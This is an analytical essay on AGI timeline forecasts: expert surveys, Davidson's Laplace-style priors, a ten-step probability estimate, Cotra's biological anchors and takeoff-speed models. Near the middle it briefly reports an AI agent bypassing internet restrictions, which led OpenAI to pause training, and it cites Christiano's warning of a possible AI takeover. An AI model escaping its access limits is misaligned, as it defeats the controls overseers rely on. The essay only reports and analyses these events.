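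| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

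The institute's experts gave a later date for AGI than the AI Impacts researchers gave for HLMI, even though they answered more than a year later, after much further progress. By definition, AGI should come sooner, because HLMI includes physical work and the institute's AGI does not. One possible reason for the later date is that the institute defines AGI in terms of occupations, and that wording also produced the late dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

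The institute also asked panellists to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predict what share of the panel would later say that each came closest to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress. The institute at first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records that it corrected the wording after readers objected. The predicted share differs from that probability because a panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. The first panellist thinks rapid progress has almost no chance of being the majority verdict. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also criticises the survey for giving panellists only three scenarios to choose from.

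### Judgement beside explicit models

Grace argues that surveys are useful despite these faults because guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI already relies on some view of the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She prefers trustworthy quantitative models where they exist.

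The research organisation Epoch AI compared five explicit models with five judgement-based forecasts, all available by late 2022. Its staff rated each for trustworthiness and used the ratings as weights to combine the forecasts within each group. The combined models gave a 27% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2050, compared with 57% for the judgement-based forecasts. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters were relying on considerable information or reasoning missing from all the models, most likely recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs.

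The best argument for surveys is that a researcher who has watched a method work, or fail for unpublished reasons, can include that experience in a probability without knowing how to write an equation for it. But Epoch AI's comparison of five models with five judgement-based forecasts can't show that such experience improved the forecasts. Epoch AI also couldn't tell how far the forecasters rejected the models' methods and how far they accepted the methods but used different inputs. The two groups also overlap, because one of the judgement-based forecasts came from Ajeya Cotra, who had built one of the models and derived her personal forecast from it.

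### How earlier forecasts have fared

None of the dates in the table above has arrived, so forecasters' track records come from other questions. Two kinds of forecaster have erred in opposite directions on those questions.

Panels have tended to underestimate AI progress, while prominent individuals have more often overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and judged only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four all named dates that were too early. They include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast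 that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts are a very small sample, and the site selects the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average.

The two records are compatible. The successful prediction and the experts' underestimates both concern scores on well-defined tests. Three of the misses concern changes in how people work, which depend on much besides what a model can do. A forecaster could greatly underestimate benchmark scores and still be about right on when AI will replace a profession. It is unclear whether AI that improves AI is more like scoring well on a test or more like changing how people work.

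Another test is how forecasts change. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so revisions should be hard to predict. The AI Impacts date went from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024. The Metaculus median was 2039 in October 2022, about 17 years away, and was six years away by July 2026. Long runs of revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters react too slowly to evidence. These runs are short, though, and the people answering have changed. Metaculus had 314 forecasters on the question in 2022 and about six times as many in 2026.

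Only one of these projects asked the same researchers twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that included people who had answered in 2016. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, whereas the dates in the later surveys moved earlier. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Small expert panels call for caution, since even a 14-year shift in their forecasts can be noise.

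Grace writes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that they differ so widely that individual predictions must be fairly inaccurate on average. She adds that we can't infer from this how accurate the group is as a whole, since errors in different directions can cancel. But errors cancel only if people make them independently, and researchers who read the same papers and use the same models may well make the same mistake.

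Forecasts over a single year could be scored sooner than longer-range ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one such survey, which the AI Digest had opened so that people could record their expectations in advance. Regular scoring would show whose judgement to trust over twelve months, but nobody will soon be able to tell whether the same people are good at forecasting 2042.

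### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026, several forecasters changed their views within weeks of one another, after METR reported faster progress inside Anthropic. The most prominent was the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) had already reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November he gave three days of public talks and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Zvi's summary of the interview, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

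Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The forecasters had read the same report, so these warnings were not independent. Zvi complains that the revisions came months late, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast their internal work was going. He asks what people had expected METR to find. If he is right, the forecasters had been giving the companies' statements too little weight, and part of November's change corrected that error. They may also have been waiting for outside confirmation, which is sensible when the companies profit from being believed.

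The AI Impacts survey's newest date, 2042, was published two months before Christiano's forecast, but it reflects what researchers thought in December 2024. No survey on that schedule could have reflected a change like November's. An individual can revise a forecast in a day, but without the many other opinions that might have balanced it.

Christiano's forecast also has a deadline, which most of the survey dates lack. If AI progress is no faster in 2027 than in 2026, he will have been visibly wrong about its speed. The takeover is harder to score because he described it as a potential outcome and Zvi's summary gives no probability. If no takeover happens in November 2027, that would be consistent with a 5% risk or a 50% one. It would be even weaker evidence about the risk if governments or companies had paused development, as he asks.

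## Probabilities from base rates and from multiplied steps

Unlike survey forecasts, two calculations of the chance of AGI show all their arithmetic, and neither relies on much theory of how AI works. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 from how long ambitious research efforts usually take. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that must all happen for AI to be able to do most human work by 2043. They multiplied the ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance.

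### Laplace's rule and new fields

Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2020, to AGI being built by the end of 2036. An AI counts as AGI under Davidson's definition only if it costs no more than a person doing the same work.

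The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession and used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then the share of successes so far, after adding one extra success and one extra failure. If each year of AI research is a trial and all n of them have failed, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2).

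By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures in a row was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 65/81, or about 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Anyone who knows how research usually goes would reject both figures. They also depend on the arbitrary choice of a year as the length of a trial. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if each trial is a month and falls to 83% if each trial is two years. The high starting probability also inflates later estimates, because Laplace's rule counts only past failures as evidence against AGI arriving next year and ignores the good reasons to doubt it that existed before research began.

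### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps the method but changes the imaginary record. Instead of one success in two trials, suppose one success in N trials. The first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, is then 1/N. After n real failures the record contains one success in N + n trials, so

chance for the next year = 1/(N + n)

Multiplying the chances of failure as before, and cancelling, gives

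chance of success within the next m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's preferred probability of AGI on the first trial is 1/300, with each year counted as one trial. After 64 failures by 2020, the chance of AGI in the sixteen years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. After six more failures, the chance in the remaining ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from 2026 |
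|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson also lets the number of imaginary successes vary. With v successes in vN imaginary trials, the first-year chance is still 1/N, but after n failures it is 1/(N + n/v), so a smaller v gives each failure more weight. The effect is small here: halving v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.

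With N = 300, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364. So researchers' failure to build AGI since the 1950s is weak evidence against AGI by 2036. A probability much lower than Davidson's requires believing that AGI looked hundreds or thousands of years away in 1956.

The figure for 2026 is lower mainly because less time remains. If the window is again sixteen years, now ending in 2042, the chance is 4.2%, the same as in 2020 after rounding. The isolated person has learned only that six more years passed without AGI, not what language models became able to do in that time. Davidson lists this ignorance as a weakness. He thought in 2021 that it made the near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI, but by 2026 it is more likely to make them too low.

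He intended the result as a prior, a probability to hold before looking at more specific evidence. Suppose someone in 2026 starts from 2.6% and thinks progress since 2020 was ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Their updated probability is 21%. With a ratio of thirty, it is 45%. The formula doesn't provide this ratio, and most of the disagreement in 2026 is about its size.

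### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by looking at reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. The full report for Open Philanthropy uses four:

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build.** Davidson lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so he cautiously assumes a 25% chance of success within a century. The formula turns this into 1/300, since 100/399 is 25%.
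- **Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020.** If every one of them had a high yearly chance, the method would predict an implausible number of transformative inventions per decade. This suggests a limit of about 1/100.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** There have been perhaps two in all of history, which suggests a limit of about 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** AI Impacts found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

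The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least informative class because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He considers the ambitious technologies the most informative, but the 25% for that class is his own judgement. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100.

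Davidson also had to decide when the trials began. At 1/300, the choice between recent dates makes little difference. Starting in 2000, around the time when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8% instead of 4.2%. Starting in 5000 BCE, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives only 0.22%, but this counts a Bronze Age year the same as a year in the computer age. When he weights years by their technological progress, the chance rises to 3.1%.

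### Counting researchers and computers

Counting years ignores how much work people do in them, so Davidson alternatively defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever devoted to AI. If that total grows at a constant percentage rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and a faster rate means more trials per year.

To set the first-trial probability, he assumes that 1/300 a year suits a field whose research grows at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown faster, by 11.4% a year over two decades, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 160 ordinary years and the next sixteen as 40. The formula gives 40/499, or 8%, almost twice the figure for calendar years. The additional past failures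 lower the estimate, but the additional future trials raise it by more.

Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far. Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by about eleven orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest run rose from a notional $1 to about $4.6 million for GPT-3. He assumed that the price would fall by another two orders of magnitude by 2036 and that the largest run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. He also judged that five doublings of computation are worth one doubling of researcher-years. These assumptions give a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 13% with the higher. Including models based on the computation done by brains and by evolution raises his central estimate to 15%.

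| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave a weight of 30% to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He chose these starting weights by intuition, then lowered the weight of any version under which AGI was likely before 2020. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

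### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. Both expected AI to advance enormously. Their estimate is so low partly because the contest set a demanding standard, which they call transformative AGI. Such an AI must be able to learn nearly all valuable tasks quickly and do them at human cost or less. They took this to mean that it must cost no more than $25 an hour, including any robot body the work needs, and be deployed on a large scale. Superhuman AI that costs too much to replace most workers would not qualify.

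Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
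| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The paper's estimate for the algorithms draws on problems that should be much easier than AGI, such as self-driving cars. Of the 31 self-driving car forecasts collected in the paper, 27 had turned out to be too early. The estimate for learning is based on how long practice takes. A person needs decades to master many jobs, and an AI chef that improves its recipe after each soufflé can't bake a hundred in a row any faster than a human chef can. An AGI invented in the late 2030s might therefore not finish its training by 2043. This argument is less convincing for software, because many copies can practise at once and share what they learn.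 The paper mentions parallel training as a possible solution but expresses doubt that it would work well enough for every job.

### Recalculating with linked steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid even when the steps depend on one another, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. People find it hard to fully imagine a world in which they have, so they tend to give estimates for a world closer to the present one, and the product comes out too low. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

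Running costs and chip production are a good test, because both depend on how much computation an AGI needs. If it needs little, it is cheap to run, and industry doesn't have to build many more chip factories. The paper says production will be easy in that case. So once running costs have fallen below $25 an hour, the chance of producing enough chips should be high. Increasing it from 46% to 90% raises the chance that both steps succeed from 7.4% to 14.4%, and the final probability from 0.40% to 0.78%.

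Linking these two steps nearly doubles the estimate but still leaves it below 1%. If we also assume that an algorithm good enough for AGI would very probably learn quickly, and raise that step from 40% to 90%, the product reaches 1.8%. Raising the robots step to 90% as well brings it to 2.6%. Ignoring correlation does make the estimate too low, as the objection says, but correcting for it in a few steps doesn't bring the estimate up to the judges' range. For a product of 10%, the ten steps would need to average about 79%, compared with 58% in the paper.

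Dividing the same process into more steps also lowers the final probability, unless the author raises the probability of each step. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. Davidson modelled AGI as several separate achievements, without assuming how many remained unfinished in 2020. He held the chance of success within a century at 25% and adjusted the parts to fit. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the extra parts moved probability from the early years to later ones.

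A more damaging problem is that half of the steps cover events that could slow progress, but none covers a surprise that could speed it up. A race between governments might bring enormous investment, or an expensive AGI might find a much cheaper design. Even an unlikely surprise can outweigh the original estimate because the product of the steps is so small. A 3% chance that one makes up for a failed step by 2043 would add about three percentage points, more than seven times that estimate.

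Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated much of this. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but say they chose steps general enough to cover many routes. They say their main restrictive assumption is that AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary semiconductor chips. They also say they did adjust for success in earlier steps. This greatly raised their figures for chip production and cheap computation, but they also estimated that the approach of AGI would make war and regulation more likely.

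They add that 0.4% isn't as extreme as it looks. They describe twenty futures without transformative AGI and two with it, so a neutral starting guess might be 9%. They concede that someone else could list two without it and twenty with it, and start at 91%. This greatly weakens the argument, because the starting guess depends on who writes the list.

This standard may be higher than a singularity requires. AI that improves AI software doesn't need a robot body, and a company might pay far more than $25 an hour for it. If we remove running costs, robots and chip production and keep the other probabilities unchanged, the product is 9%. This figure is rough because the other probabilities were conditional on those steps, but it shows that the paper's estimates don't imply a tiny chance of AI that can do AI research.

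### What 2025 and 2026 have tested

Events have cast doubt on the estimates for some of the steps without settling any of them. The best evidence on learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system must work out how unfamiliar virtual environments behave. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% under standard conditions, up from about 0.5% for the best system in March. This makes the 40% estimate look low for tasks on a computer. It is weaker evidence about work that requires slow practice in the physical world.

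Chip production is also further ahead than a sceptic might have expected. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the four companies' planned investment is 77% higher than the year before. Whether that is enough depends on how many chips an AGI needs, and the paper's estimates range from about 100,000 silicon wafers to a billion.

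An AI-caused delay has already happened on a small scale. The authors imagined a very capable AI that advises people to slow down. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) instead describes a company halting work because of what its system did. Such pauses would count as a failure of this step only if they pushed transformative AGI past 2043. Governments have so far done less than the authors feared. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the American accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

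A few years without a major war, pandemic or depression raise the estimate only slightly. If those three risks were spread evenly over the two decades to 2043, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the final probability by about 9%, from 0.40% to 0.44%. The authors expect the danger of war to grow as AGI approaches, so the true adjustment is probably smaller.

### Data and judgement in the two estimates

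Davidson takes the years of failure, the growth of research and the price of computation from records, but even these inputs are uncertain. His sources for the growth in AI researchers range from 3% to 21% a year, which moves his researcher-based estimate for 2036 from 3.2% to 11%. With growth at 11%, moving the first-trial probability across his preferred range changes the estimate from 3.3% to 13%. A better count of researchers would therefore reduce the uncertainty almost as much as agreement on the first-trial probability. But Davidson has to judge how closely AGI resembles the projects in a reference class, because no record can establish this.

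Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use data within the steps, but all ten probabilities are their own estimates. For example, they assume one severe depression every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance of one in twenty years, and judge that half of such depressions would delay AGI beyond 2043. They therefore put the probability of avoiding such a delay at 95%.

The authors give their lowest probability to the step on running costs and support it with their most technical argument. They estimate that a brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that an AGI matching it would have cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. The report for Open Philanthropy uses 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would lower the cost on the same hardware to between $1 and $10 an hour. If we accept the smaller number and raise the probability of this step to 80%, the chance of transformative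 AGI by 2043 becomes 2%, five times the published figure.

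## From computing power to a date and a takeoff speed

Several forecasters have also used estimates of how many operations a brain performs each second to predict when AGI will arrive. They estimated how much computation would produce an AI of similar ability, then worked out when a company could afford it. The method has a poor early record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

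Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. Since 2020, forecasters have mostly used the amount of computation needed for training, and they account for better algorithms by counting effective compute. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten. These models estimate a date for AGI, and some also estimate takeoff speed, measured as the time between AI that can do a modest share of human work and AI that can do all of it.

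### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI) with 2020 methods. She had in mind a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest training run of 2019, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP.

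Her main approach imagines a neural network a little larger than the brain. She put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many. Judging by the networks of 2020, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The cost of training it is

training computation = F × H × D

where F is the model's operations per second of experience, H is the seconds of experience in each data point, and D is the number of data points. D rises with the number of parameters, though a little more slowly.

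Cotra was least sure about H, which she called the effective horizon length. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback about once a second, while one learning to master a new field might have to work for months before anyone can tell how well it did. A comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the report's median for D as 22 trillion. With that value, the formula gives about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP for a horizon of 32 seconds and about 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP for a horizon of one month, some 80,000 times more.

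She considered three ranges of horizon and three other comparisons with biology, and gave each a probability of being the right guide.

| Anchor | How much computation training takes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About 1,000 times what a brain does by age 32, or 10²⁷ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds or minutes per data point, about 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
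| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, hours or days per data point | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, months or years per data point, up to about 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | As much as all animals' nervous systems have done, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm, performing 10⁴ operations a second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, they would have performed 10⁴¹ operations in total. She thought this amount or less would very probably be enough. By this count, AlphaStar's whole training run used fewer operations than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

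She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machines learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. Companies could also already afford a training run of the size this anchor implies, and none had produced transformative AI. For the same reason, she ruled out requirements below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

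Each anchor has a wide spread around its central value. Epoch AI puts the full range at 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. The probabilities in the table are Cotra's judgements, which she described as debatable.

### From a requirement to a date

These trends can be used to estimate roughly when a computing requirement will be met. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. According to Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra also assumed that the cost of the largest training run would eventually reach about $200 billion and then grow only as fast as the economy. Computation per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms would each double every two and a half years.

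At 2020 prices, $200 billion would have bought 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and a requirement of 10³⁶ is 50 million times larger. If two quantities each double every two and a half years, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.74 a year and takes 32 years to grow 50 million-fold. The requirement would then be met in 2052, close to the 2050 that Cotra's full model gives for it. Averaged over all the anchors, her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

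In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason in the *Two-year update* is that she now thought a less capable AI would be enough. If it could do most machine-learning research, it would speed up the remaining work. For example, if developers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. Writing and testing code also gives quick feedback, so training might need only short horizons.

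The ten-year change is therefore partly due to a change in the event she was forecasting. She also changed her forecast because deep learning had kept improving with scale and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. As evidence against the change, she noted that companies had built fewer useful products from language models than she had expected.

### How the trends compare with what happened

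By 2025 there were five years of data to check the assumptions against. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI's measurements. The first figure for expected growth below is implied by the other two.

| Growth each year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
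| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, and most of her error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 system halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two and a half years because researchers can tune their methods to a fixed benchmark more easily than to a goal nobody has reached. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

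Her argument was reasonable, but her adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress on algorithms differs about tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones like the 2012 benchmark, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

The effect compounds, so after five years effective compute is about 600 times larger if it grows 3.6 times a year and about 140,000 times larger if it grows 10.7 times a year. In the rough calculation above, replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with three times a year moves the date from 2052 to 2033, with the brain estimate and the $200 billion budget unchanged.

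These measurements are uncertain. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) also uses Epoch AI's data but estimates growth of about 12 times a year, combining 4 to 5 times for computation with 3 times for algorithms. He puts the growth in Davidson's original model at only 2.5 times. Anyone with a company's hardware and electricity records could count its computation directly, but the efficiency of algorithms has to be inferred from how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same score. Crox adds that better algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on computation.

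### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, which Astral Codex Ten reviews in *Biological Anchors*. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected AI researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as engineers who could not build an aeroplane in 1900 could build one in 1920.

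No such change of approach has happened so far, and AI has improved largely through more computation, as Cotra assumed. This supports her trends more than her anchors, because even if AI improves steadily with computation, AGI could still require far more or far less of it than a brain-sized network would.

The effect of the Chinchilla result on Cotra's forecast suggests that the brain was a poor guide to model size. That result, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, showed that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little data. With a better balance, the same computation produced a better model. This should bring AGI closer, but it had the opposite effect in Cotra's framework because she had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. Readers of her 2022 update objected that a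 discovery that makes training more efficient should not delay the forecast.

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to find limits. The evolution anchor is the best example. It is hard to argue that training must take more computation than evolution did, so the date when that much becomes affordable is a plausible latest date. But the limits are 18 orders of magnitude apart, from AlphaStar's 10²³ to evolution's 10⁴¹.

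This width spans fewer years if effective compute grows faster. At 3.6 times a year, effective compute takes 1.8 years to grow tenfold, so 18 orders of magnitude take 32 years. At 10.7 times a year, they take about 17. Astral Codex Ten also finds that the high and low anchors nearly cancel, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

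A criticism by the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist has held up better. He argued that a model that looks elaborate could depend on one or two trends, and pointed out that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research added that she had entered such trends as single values instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

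Astral Codex Ten concludes that the model was nearly right, because with corrected trends it gives about 2030. This supports the model less than it seems to, because AGI has not arrived. The corrected date can be compared only with current opinion, and many of the people who hold that opinion have seen the same trends. Some forecasters no longer base their estimates of the required compute on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that sets the required effective compute from the length of coding tasks AI can complete.

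### The distance from 20% to 100%

Davidson's 2023 model starts from Cotra's figures and estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. People earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

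The first step is to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. He had little to go on:

- **Language models.** GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would cover the distance, which suggests about five orders of magnitude.
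- **Brains.** People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher. If that held over a tenfold increase, it would add about 120 points, which suggests only one or two orders.
- **Horizons.** If 20% of tasks need only short-horizon training and the rest need long horizons, the gap is more than five orders.
- **Workplaces.** Fitting AI into half of a job can be nearly as hard as replacing the whole job, which makes the gap smaller.

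The brain comparison extrapolates a weak relationship far beyond the people in whom it was measured. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is only as reliable a guide as Davidson's impression of the two models' abilities. The input of 10,000 is therefore a judgment informed partly by measurements.

### How long it takes without feedback

If AI gives no help with research, the time needed to cross the gap is its size in orders of magnitude divided by the yearly growth of effective compute. Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. A gap of four orders takes 4/1.18 years, or about 3.4. At the ends of Davidson's range, a gap of one order takes ten months and a gap of eight takes 6.8 years.

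Davidson expected slower growth and got eight years from a similar calculation. He assumed that companies would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run would then triple each year until it reached a limit. This gives growth of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later.

The faster version also depends on training spending continuing to grow. Crox estimates that this spending grows about 2.5 times a year, while hardware gives 35% to 60% more computation per dollar each year. If spending stopped growing and algorithms kept improving 3 times a year, effective compute would grow only 4 to 5 times a year, and closing the same gap would take about six years. Crox expects spending growth to become hard to sustain around 2030, when a company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres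 to train its next model.

### What feedback adds

AI doesn't have to do all of a job to speed it up. Suppose it automates half of the tasks in research. People can then put all their time into the other half, so twice as much gets done, provided AI keeps up with its own share. AI can also do much more of its half than people did, which helps further until the human tasks hold everything up. Davidson's formula for a share x of tasks is

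least gain = 1/(1 − x)
greatest gain = 1/(1 − x)³

The exponent of 3 reflects his best guess about how badly the remaining human tasks would limit progress.

| Share of tasks automated | Least gain | Greatest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 125 times |

Adding these gains to the 3.4-year calculation cuts the time needed to cross the gap to about 1.9 years with the smallest gain and about 0.8 years with the largest. This assumes that the automated share rises linearly from 20% to 100% over the four orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, and that automation speeds up work on algorithms but not the supply of chips. Both figures are too short if ideas become harder to find or if AI researchers have to wait for computers to run experiments.

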